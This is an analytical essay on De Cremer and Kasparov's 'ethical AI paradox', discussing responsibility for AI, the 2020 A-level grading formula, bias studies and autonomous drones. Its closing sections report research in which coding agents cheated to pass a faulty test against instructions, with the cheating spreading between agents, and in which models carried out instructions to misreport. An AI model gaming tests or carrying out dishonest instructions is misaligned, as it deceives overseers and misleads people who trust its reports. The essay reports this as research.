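# The "ethical AI paradox" of David De Cremer and Garry Kasparov: does better technology need more human responsibility?

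## What do De Cremer and Kasparov argue?

The "ethical AI paradox" is the idea that people need to take more responsibility for artificial intelligence as it improves, even though a better machine might seem to need less supervision. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) named the idea in *The ethical AI—paradox*, a short opinion paper for the journal *AI and Ethics*. They argue that AI has no ethics of its own and that people stay responsible for whatever it does. They therefore say that people need more training in ethics, alongside the technical training that governments already promote.

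### The authors and the paper

David De Cremer is a Belgian social psychologist who studies why people in organisations behave well or badly. According to his Wikipedia article, he founded a centre for behavioural ethics at the Rotterdam School of Management in 2009. Researchers in this field study what people actually do when they face ethical choices, and why. In *Managing unethical behavior in organizations*, De Cremer and Vandekerckhove (2016) say this descriptive work complements older philosophical approaches, which prescribe what people should do. De Cremer came to AI from behavioural ethics. "I am not a computer scientist," he told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, in an interview about his book *Leadership by Algorithm* (2020). He expected AI to take over the routine parts of management, so he thought training in "soft skills" would matter more. By 2021 he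 was running a centre on AI at the National University of Singapore's business school.

In 1997, Garry Kasparov became the first world chess champion to lose a match to a computer, IBM's Deep Blue. Afterwards he promoted "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team against another such pair. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he describes a 2005 tournament won by two amateurs running three computers at once. They beat grandmasters and stronger machines because they were better at handling their computers. Kasparov draws a similar lesson for AI generally in an interview with the technology magazine Verdict: "The solution isn't less technology, but better humans." He also says that people cannot escape responsibility for what they create, because people have free will and machines do not.

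The joint paper is four pages long. The journal received it on 13 June 2021, accepted it on 17 June and published it online on 24 June, then placed it at the front of its 2022 volume. De Cremer wrote or co-wrote four of its nine references, and the other five are press or web items. The paper has no data or experiments, so its claims depend on its reasoning and a few examples from the news.

### The argument in six steps

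De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) do not number their steps, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. AI increasingly makes decisions in organisations. Firms use it as a tool, an adviser or even a manager, so it affects more and more of what happens to people.

2. People attribute human qualities to AI, and so begin to treat it as responsible for its own actions. Meanwhile, technology companies present ethics as a technical problem. The paper's examples are Google's offer of ethics as a service, Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress and a remark by Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. By the authors' account, Zuckerberg offered AI as the fix for everything from hate speech to terrorist recruitment, and LeCun suggested that since biased data lead to biased algorithms, one should find unbiased data.

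3. AI has no intentions, and nothing can be good or bad on its own account without them. It only reflects the people who make it and the data they give it. Complaining about its bias, as the British government's school-grading algorithm led many to do, is "like complaining about the image in the mirror".

4. A computer can decide, in the sense of calculating its way to an action that someone has programmed. It cannot choose, because choosing takes judgment and only humans have that. When a military drone attacks without a specific order, the drone has decided, but the people who programmed it have chosen.

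5. People therefore cannot pass their responsibility to an algorithm. The excuse "the algorithm did it" should, the authors write, "not even be part of our vocabulary".

6. It follows that people need training in ethics as well as in digital skills, so that they can think through the consequences of using AI and recognise a moral dilemma when they meet one.

De Cremer and Kasparov conflate two mistakes in their complaint about technology companies. One is to treat AI as a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame. The other is to treat ethics as an engineering job. They say in their abstract that society, under the companies' influence, is coming to accept that AI "has its own ethical compass", yet all three of their company examples are about engineering. LeCun's remark, as they report it, is close to their own view, since they too trace an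 algorithm's bias to the data and people behind it. But they would address the bias by training people, while he would fix the data.

De Cremer and Kasparov also want technical work to make data analysis more transparent and interpretable. They think even a biased algorithm can be useful, because it can reveal biases people did not know they had. It is then up to people to get rid of those biases.

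The training they have in mind comes directly from De Cremer's field. People would learn when they are most likely to behave badly and apply that knowledge to designing and using AI. The authors do not say who should teach this, how long it should take or how to tell whether it worked. They also worry that an "almost obsessive focus on digital upskilling" will erode people's social skills, but cite no evidence for this.

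### Deciding and choosing

De Cremer and Kasparov distinguish deciding from choosing, which lets them grant that a machine makes decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. They credit the distinction to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. The book is not in their reference list, and their paraphrase does not quite match it.

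The contrast between deciding and choosing is certainly Weizenbaum's. Berry (2023) quotes his line "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing" in *The Limits of Computation*. But in that passage Weizenbaum was writing about people, who he thought had accepted science's promise of power and given up their own power to choose in exchange. De Cremer and Kasparov add that choice comes from judgment, which computers lack. This explanation sounds more like an online summary such as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which describes choice as "the product of judgment".

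Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but wrote in another passage that Berry quotes that "they ought not be given such tasks". He did not mean the first point as praise, adding that computers can also flip coins in very sophisticated ways. He thought they might reach correct decisions in some cases, but always on grounds that no human being should accept. His claim was about what people should hand over to machines, and De Cremer and Kasparov turn it into a claim about what machines are able to do, which is riskier because a better machine might refute it.

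The philosopher James Moor (1979) answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, three years after the book came out. He described a program that played checkers by looking ahead, evaluating the possible positions and picking a move, and he called this decision-making in the full sense. He thought people should find out by testing how good computers could become at harder decisions. Yet he too concluded that computers cause outcomes without being legally or morally responsible for them. He did not prove this, because he relied partly on the assumption that the computers in question are not persons. Still, his argument suggests that De Cremer and Kasparov could keep their conclusion about responsibility and drop the claim that only humans can judge.

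### Responsibility, accountability and liability

De Cremer and Kasparov use both "responsibility" and "accountability" without defining either. The difference matters, as does a legal term they leave out. Moor describes a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, or having a duty to see that it goes well. In this case it lies with the executives who chose to cut the jobs. Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome to someone entitled to ask. The chief executive may owe the board an explanation even if a deputy made the choice. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. If the program misread some hiring dates, the company might owe money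 to the people it wrongly dismissed, even though nobody there had acted badly.

The spokesman's announcement hides the executives' role. Weizenbaum had the same worry in 1972, when he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for what the machine says (quoted in Berry).

The 2021 paper is mainly about moral responsibility, since its argument depends on intention and choice. It settles little about liability, because a legislature can make a company pay for harm regardless of what anyone intended.

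### Three readings of "more responsibility"

The paper's subtitle says that better technology needs "more and not less human responsibility". That could mean at least three things:

- Responsibility stays with people, however capable the technology becomes.
- Responsibility grows, because more powerful technology raises the stakes.
- People need more skill to carry the responsibility they already have.

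De Cremer and Kasparov spend most of the paper arguing that responsibility stays with people. Their points about intentions, mirrors and judgment all support that claim, which fills page 2 of the journal version. Their case for more skill takes up most of page 3. They give little more than one sentence on page 1 to the idea that responsibility itself grows, repeating the old saying that greater power brings greater responsibility.

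Even that sentence does not quite link the growing power of machines to growing human duties. The power that De Cremer and Kasparov have just described belongs to the technology, and they go on to ask whether AI is equipped to be a responsible actor. They answer that it is not, but they never make that link.

Kasparov was plainer on Twitter, where he announced the paper on 28 June 2021 and wrote that more powerful and autonomous technology requires "greater accountability for its human creators and operators". The post now appears above the paper's text on his website.

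Two arguments that seem sound could supply the missing step, but De Cremer and Kasparov make neither. The first is that if a hundred firms use the same hiring software, one careless choice by its designer does harm in a hundred places, so the designer has more reason to take care. The second comes from Moor, who argued in 1979 that delegating a decision means delegating control, and that people then have a "continuing responsibility" to ask how anyone has shown that the computer is competent and why it should decide in place of a person. People who delegate more decisions have to ask these questions more often.

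How much of a paradox there is also depends on the reading. The word appears only in the paper's title and keywords, and De Cremer and Kasparov use it to mean a clash with expectation, not a contradiction that follows from acceptable premises, as a logician would. People usually have to do less when their tools improve, so business leaders start to think, in the paper's words, "ethics, isn't that what we have AI for now?" It is mildly surprising if people's responsibility merely stays the same, and much more surprising if they have to become more skilled at ethics because their machines have become more skilled at everything else.

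### Hedges and omissions

De Cremer and Kasparov waver over how long their claims will remain true. They write on page 2 of the journal version that AI "in its current capacity" cannot be the one responsible, and on page 3 that the technology "as it exists today" is no substitute for a human ethical compass. Statements like these are about the AI of June 2021, and better AI could make them false.

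Elsewhere on page 2, De Cremer and Kasparov say categorically that AI "cannot be made intrinsically more ethical" than other technologies, or even than humans, because humans build it and it reflects their biases. That reason would apply to future systems as much as to those of 2021. They also deny ("We cannot!") that people can "trivially" design machines more ethical than themselves, in the way that a programmer can write a chess program far stronger than its author. Kasparov knows better than most how far a program can outplay the people who wrote it, so a reader might expect an explanation of why ethics should be different, but the only one they give is that AI reflects human biases. The word "trivially" also leaves open that people could design more ethical machines with effort.

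De Cremer wavered in the same way in his interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He said that humans have certain qualities that technology "will never have". But he also said that if researchers managed to train machines the way people educate children, they would come closer to handling moral grey areas as humans do.

The paper's largest gap is that it does not make clear which humans are responsible. At different points De Cremer and Kasparov assign responsibility to whoever uses the technology, the people who programmed it, the big technology companies and human decision-makers in general. These groups have different amounts of control. A manager who buys a system cannot inspect how its developer trained it, and the developer may never learn what the manager does with it. De Cremer and Kasparov give no rule for dividing responsibility among these groups. Kasparov did list who is responsible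 in his Verdict interview, naming technology's creators, legislators and users, but he did not say how much responsibility each has.

De Cremer and Kasparov's remedy also fits poorly with their criticism. Their harshest passage is about technology companies, which they say find it convenient to blame "anything else except themselves when something goes wrong". Yet they propose education rather than any new duty for those companies, in law or in company procedures. They also do not discuss human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person review, correct or stop what an AI system does. A manager could complete the best ethics course available and still have no way to see why the software rejected an applicant, and no authority to overrule the decision.

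## Can an AI have ethics of its own, or does it only reflect ours?

De Cremer and Kasparov think an AI cannot be more ethical than the people who use it, because whatever looks like good or bad conduct in its output comes from people. Their call to train people depends on this claim. If it were false, a company might do better to rely on the AI than to send its managers on a course.

De Cremer and Kasparov deny that AI has intentions. They also believe it shows nothing that was not already in its data, so it can only mirror people. They reject the comparison with chess programs for the same reason.

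These claims can be false independently of each other. A system with no intentions might still give better moral advice than most people, just as a pocket calculator adds better than they do without understanding arithmetic. A system that only copied people could also give better advice than most if it copied the wiser ones.

### From "in its current capacity" to "never"

De Cremer and Narayanan (2023) are more definite about future AI than the 2021 paper, which hedged. In *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical*, they write that AI's inability to make ethical decisions is "not due to its present-day technological limitations" and that no future breakthrough will remove it.

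De Cremer and Narayanan object that official guidelines for AI focus mostly on whether a system's outcomes fit agreed rules. They think an ethical decision-maker also needs moral agency, a firm intention to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and the ability to take responsibility. They argue that rules only reflect how people judged earlier cases, whereas "every ethical decision is a new decision". Machine learning finds patterns in earlier cases, so on this view it can provide clues about a new case but cannot settle it. Intention also requires mental states and awareness, which they say AI does not have.

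De Cremer and Kasparov's conclusion covers all future AI systems, but most of their evidence is about the systems of their day, which they describe as bad at analogies and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Better engineering might fix both problems. Their only other support is the statement that intentionality, care and responsibility are "deeply human attributes", which is what they needed to show.

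### The school grades of 2020

De Cremer and Kasparov's main example of AI as a mirror is the formula England used to grade A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18 and universities use for admission. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of COVID-19, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have got and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

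The teachers were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), their grades would have raised the share at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ministers wanted results close to those of earlier years, so Ofqual adjusted the grades with a formula. For each school, subject and grade, it calculated

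P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the percentage of the school's recent pupils who got that grade or better. The percentages that national data would predict from pupils' earlier exam results are q for this year's class and p for the previous ones, and r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were on record. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had got a B or better. This year's class had stronger earlier results (q was 43.7% and p was 38.3%), and r was 0.89, so the prediction rose to 47.5%. In a class of 35, the top 17 pupils in the teachers' ranking were therefore predicted a B or better. A later step moved some borderline pupils up or down to fit national totals.

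For a class of that size, the formula did not use the grades the teachers had proposed. It used a pupil's own earlier results only as part of the profile of the class. An excellent pupil at a school with a poor record could therefore lose out, however highly the teachers rated them. Across 718,276 A-level entries, the formula lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, nearly all of them by one grade. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged.

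Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results predict very little. Below about 15 pupils, counting both current and past classes, it gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and the smallest classes kept those grades entirely. Ofqual expected this to be lenient and considered marking everyone else down to compensate, but decided that would be unfair to pupils in large classes. In Latin, where most classes were small, the share of pupils getting an A or better ended up 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with a difference of 0.4 points in mathematics. Private schools probably gained most from the rule, because they enter an average of only 9.4 pupils per A-level subject, according to an estimate reported by Channel 4.

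De Cremer and Kasparov say that the downgrading hit pupils from poorer schools in particular, but the figures by pupils' social background are more mixed. In Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the formula cut the share of pupils getting a C or better by 10.4 percentage points among the poorest third and 8.3 among the richest third. For A or better, the cuts were 10.4 points for the poorest third and 11.4 for the richest. Ofqual also warned that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more than other pupils', which would explain some of the larger cut at C or better.

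After the protests, officials gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Schools Week later reported Ofqual's finding that the formula's grades would have kept the link between pupils' backgrounds and their results slightly closer to normal.

The formula reflected the inequality in earlier years' results because officials had decided that 2020 should look like earlier years. De Cremer and Kasparov, however, say the algorithm was meant to reduce teachers' bias and instead "amplified this bias". But the bias that Ofqual found in the teachers' grades was mostly generosity, and the formula removed most of it, cutting the share at B or above from 65% to 54%. The formula was unfair because it tied pupils to the record of earlier pupils and exempted small classes. Both rules came from Ofqual's staff, who compared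 several options and published their reasons, not from a prejudice hidden in the data.

The case therefore supports De Cremer and Kasparov's claim about human responsibility more strongly than their claim that AI mirrors us. It is also a weak example of AI, since anyone with the tables could have worked out a school's prediction by hand.

### Testing the mirror

The word "amplified" is a problem for De Cremer and Kasparov, because an ordinary mirror does not enlarge what it reflects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI amplifies human biases in experiments with 1,401 people.

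Researchers showed 50 people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as sad, increasing the bias from three percentage points to fifteen.

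Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise in people's answers was the cause. People had been right only 63% of the time, so the network could improve its predictions by relying on their bias towards "sad". To check this, the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, and its own bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every group sad.

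The bias then spread back to people. Another 50 participants judged each face, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last round, they said it 61% of the time in their first answers, before seeing the network's answer for that face. A group who saw other people's answers did not drift this way. When the researchers passed the network's answers off as a person's, the figure in the last round was 55%, so part of the effect seems to come from how people regard AI.

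The researchers found something similar with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. After looking at these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before.

These results count against the mirror claim in two ways. The network could be much more biased than the people it learned from, but it could also be much more accurate than they were. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time. They knew those answers because they had made the faces by blending a happy photograph with a sad one, but moral questions rarely have known correct answers.

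De Cremer and Narayanan accept that AI amplifies bias but see an advantage in it, arguing that larger biases are easier to understand and harder to ignore. Glickman and Sharot found otherwise in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates worse by as much as an accurate one improved them, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

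*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) offers better support for the hope that AI can teach people about their biases. It reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings whose hosts had names that sounded Black or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might affect such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings and asked how much bias had influenced them. Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as theirs. Others saw their own ratings but were told that an algorithm or another person had made them, and another group saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their choices.

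People saw more bias in ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, even when the ratings were their own. They saw about as much bias in these as in other people's ratings. In the final experiment, they could also correct the ratings. They made more corrections to those they believed were an algorithm's, which left those ratings less biased.

The two sets of results are compatible. Celiktutan and her colleagues told people which bias to look for, while Glickman and Sharot's participants had no warning and absorbed the bias. Pointing out the bias in an algorithm's output probably lets people learn something about bias instead of absorbing it.

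A further difficulty for De Cremer and Kasparov is that people see bias in an algorithm partly because they do not recognise it as their own. Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening than bias in themselves, and that they blame the algorithm. The experiments showed that people would correct ratings they took to be a machine's, but not that they went on to make fairer decisions of their own, which is what De Cremer and Kasparov hope for.

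### Could an AI have its own ethics?

The claim that AI produces nothing new looks much weaker now than it did in 2021. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Every theorem that a human proves is already implicit in the rules of mathematics, so the counterexample can't be dismissed as unoriginal just because it was implicit in the rules of algebra that the model had learned.

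This removes one argument that the model could not have morals, though it doesn't show that it has them. A system that can find unnoticed consequences in algebra might also detect that a company's hiring contradicts its stated principles. De Cremer and Narayanan nearly grant this when they say that AI can capture truths about people's moral decisions that people had missed.

Developers try to choose a model's values, so the model does not simply take on whatever values are in its data, as the mirror image suggests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants them to have. The company even hopes that Claude may come to see some ethical questions more clearly than people do. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, catalogued 3,307 values that Claude expressed across hundreds of thousands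 of real conversations. Claude usually supported users' values when these were benign but resisted others, such as moral nihilism, so it did not simply mirror its users. The study measured only the values in Claude's answers, though, and a model could express a value without holding it in any deeper sense.

What would it take for the values to be the model's own? Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions:

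- Moral reasoning: the AI works out for itself which moral principles it should follow, as well as applying principles it was given.
- Moral intentionality: it aims to do right and avoid wrong on the basis of those principles.
- Moral reflection: it examines its principles critically and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu defines all three by what a system can do, and does not require consciousness or feelings. The argument begins with Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue in 1997. Observers did not credit Deep Blue with understanding chess, because they could explain its wins by massive calculation and rules that people had written. They spoke differently about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo and its successors found strategies that were new to professionals, who began to study them. Lu thinks something similar could happen with a moral AI. If it handled unfamiliar cases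 well, developed principles that nobody had given it and taught people something about morality, the simplest explanation would be that it had a morality of its own.

Lu does not think that current models meet the conditions. Lu largely agrees with De Cremer and Kasparov about them, and calls today's AI ethics an extension of its designers' ethics. But Lu gives little support for this view, saying that language models produce moral judgments by predicting the next word and cannot derive their own principles. The first claim is about how the models work, although the test is supposed to be about what they can do. Lu reports no attempt to check the second claim.

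Defenders of the 2021 paper can reply, among other things, that trained values are still human choices, because people at Anthropic wrote the constitution and decided how to train Claude on it. That is true, and it matters for who is responsible. But the values may also be the model's own, just as people have ethics of their own even though they get many of their values from parents and teachers.

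A stronger reply is that behaving well does not make something a moral agent. A model could give excellent advice on every dilemma and still not deserve praise or blame. Lu makes a similar distinction between conforming to moral norms and having a morality, and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires consciousness.

De Cremer and Kasparov do not give the best reply, which is that ethics, unlike chess, has no agreed score. Every game of chess or Go ends in a result that both players accept. AlphaGo's successors could improve by playing against themselves because the rules determined who had won. In ethics, developers have to rely on human raters or on principles that people wrote. These might be wrong, and there is no final result to reveal the error.

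Some parts of ethics do have something like a score, however. Most people agree that a landlord should not treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because one has a Black-sounding name. De Cremer and Narayanan describe checking a system for this by changing the applicant's race, leaving everything else the same and seeing whether the decision changes. Someone could give people the same test and compare the results. If the system did better, it would be more ethical than those people in one narrow but important respect, whatever was going on inside it.

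Researchers can test whether a model sticks to its principles in situations unlike its training, or whether people who take its advice later think they acted better. But no experiment can show whether "having ethics" requires awareness. De Cremer and Narayanan include awareness in their idea of intention and Lu does not, so they could observe the same behaviour and still disagree about whether the system had ethics. De Cremer and Kasparov's claim that AI cannot be more ethical than people could be about its conduct or its moral agency. If it is about conduct, it is already doubtful for tasks with an agreed standard. A claim about agency is much easier to defend, but only because no amount of good behaviour would count against it.

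## If nobody chose what an AI did, who is responsible?

Even if no AI can be a moral agent, it does not follow that some person is responsible for whatever an AI does. De Cremer and Kasparov connect the two claims by pointing out that people chose to build the system, give it data and put it to work. This is true of every AI, but people often make choices that lead to harm without deserving blame for it. A host who invites a friend to dinner is not to blame if a drunk driver hits the friend on the way. For someone to be responsible, their earlier choice has to be connected to the harm in the right way, and De Cremer and Kasparov's main example of such a connection is a military drone.

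### The drone in Libya

According to De Cremer and Kasparov, a UN report revealed that a drone had attacked people "without being specifically ordered to". In their view, treating the drone as responsible is like saying that "a gun fired itself after a person pulled the trigger". They write that people had programmed the drone to attack targets and had loaded coordinates into its software.

They cite a news story, The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, rather than the UN report, and they drop the headline's "may".

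The report came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country. It describes a 2020 offensive by forces loyal to the UN-backed government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the Panel, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The Panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

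The Panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, and it listed the drone among Turkey's violations of the embargo. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone while operating on its own, or that one killed anybody. As James Vincent pointed out in The Verge, the "or" in the Panel's sentence makes it unclear which weapons did the hunting. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross. Vincent took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the original it refers to their air-defence systems. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer later denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously.

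The Panel does not mention coordinates in its paragraphs on these weapons. The word "find" suggests that the weapon looks for its own target. The Independent reported the manufacturer's description of a drone that selects targets by classifying what its camera sees. An operator might still enter coordinates for the area to search, but that is a much looser instruction than the coordinates of a person.

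This weakens the comparison with a gun. Someone who aims at a person and pulls the trigger knows who will be hit and when. But the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose the specific target", according to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that Rešlová also reprints.

A land mine would have been a better comparison. The soldier who buries one does not know who will step on it, yet nobody thinks the mine is responsible. De Cremer and Kasparov could therefore keep their conclusion, but on the grounds that the soldier chose to put strangers at risk, even without choosing the death. Hitoshi Nasu argues similarly in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders always answer for the weapons they use, and that they can meet their legal duties by limiting where an autonomous drone operates, for example to areas without civilians.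 A commander who sends a drone knowing that it cannot recognise an attempt to surrender may in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is illegal.

Weapons are made to cause harm, so their users can hardly claim to be surprised by it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system built for a harmless purpose does damage that nobody wanted.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. A responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, we can tell from the instructions who had control. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a normal candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because you had no reason to expect that.

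Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making her miss a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The lift also had no defect in the ordinary sense, because errors are a necessary part of learning by trial and error.

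Matthias thinks programmers lose more control with each new technique. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct a mistake, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases where blaming anyone would be unjust.

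Matthias could accept everything De Cremer and Kasparov say about earlier choices. Engineers chose the learning method, and somebody chose to install the lift. But he would deny that either choice gave anyone enough control over that half-hour to deserve blame for it. De Cremer and Kasparov need a further argument to answer him, and other writers have offered several.

One objection is that Matthias requires too much foresight for responsibility. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, even if the particular case was unforeseeable. The engineers could have foreseen that the lift would sometimes strand people, and they could have capped the waiting time. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point", but it would still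 give the executive someone to hold responsible.

If everybody has taken reasonable care, nobody has been negligent. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that detects lung cancer in places with no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If it wrongly tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, there may be nobody to blame. But careful doctors also make mistakes for which nobody blames them, so the example doesn't clearly show a problem with our idea of responsibility.

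*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, relies more on duties that come with a role. A laboratory scientist, for example, should check glass tubes for cracks whether or not one ever breaks. The chapter argues that because nobody can predict exactly what an autonomous system will decide, its developers have to think harder than other engineers about what might go wrong. Matthias treats the same unpredictability as an excuse. Both can be right, because developers can be excused for a particular outcome and still have had a duty to take care beforehand.

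Under strict liability, the law names someone who must pay regardless of fault. People can also accept similar responsibility voluntarily. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, mention a proposal that a sufficiently senior person accept responsibility for military robots in advance, and note that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents. Victims get paid, but they may not get an explanation, and a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

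Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make a related complaint about purely legal solutions. They think "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can open a gap in each:

- Culpability is deserving blame for wrongdoing. An automated car might crash in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an AI may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient.
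- Public accountability is the same duty for public bodies. A government may rely on a private company's system that citizens cannot easily examine.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Engineers or managers may think only about the technical benefits.

The ethics training that De Cremer and Kasparov propose is aimed at active responsibility and would do little for the patient who wants an explanation.

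Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps in blame long before AI, because so many people contribute to what they do. The Cambridge chapter illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how responsible each was. Most AI failures probably resemble the ferry disaster more than Matthias's lift. The 2021 paper tries only to show that some human is responsible, which does not help much in such cases.

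### Agents that broke their instructions

Companies now use AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Researchers have caught them doing things nobody asked for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code that cheated to pass the test.

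Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

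Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. We therefore cannot infer from the results how often this happens in real companies. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

Still, this is close to what worried Matthias. The behaviour spread even though the users had prohibited it. The models never changed but behaved differently because of what they had read, so the spread did not require a machine that keeps learning after its release.

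Even so, people made choices that mattered. Somebody wrote the faulty test, and somebody decided that the system would accept whatever passed. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told. A manager who wrote such a sentence in 2025 could reasonably claim not to have known its effect. That excuse is weaker now that Vaid has published the result, so a responsibility gap can narrow as people learn how their systems fail.

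The choice of model matters too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A careful buyer would have to test models on their own kind of work.

### The temptation to delegate

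De Cremer and Kasparov worry that people will blame the algorithm after something goes wrong. There is some evidence that people are also tempted, before anything goes wrong, to hand a task to a machine because it might do what they would rather not do themselves.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten rolls of a die. They paid one US cent for each point reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. When they had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train it, about 50% chose honest data. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full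 accuracy. In a second experiment, where delegating was optional, the results were much the same among those who delegated.

The 15% is hard to interpret because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the size of the false reports, but random turning would inflate those too. The drop from 95% to 75% is stronger evidence, because those participants had to spell out the lie.

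In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human helper or an AI. In the die task, there was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human to. But across this task and a tax-reporting one, the AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat fully, while human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost the helpers money. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they complied considerably less when explicitly forbidden to misreport.

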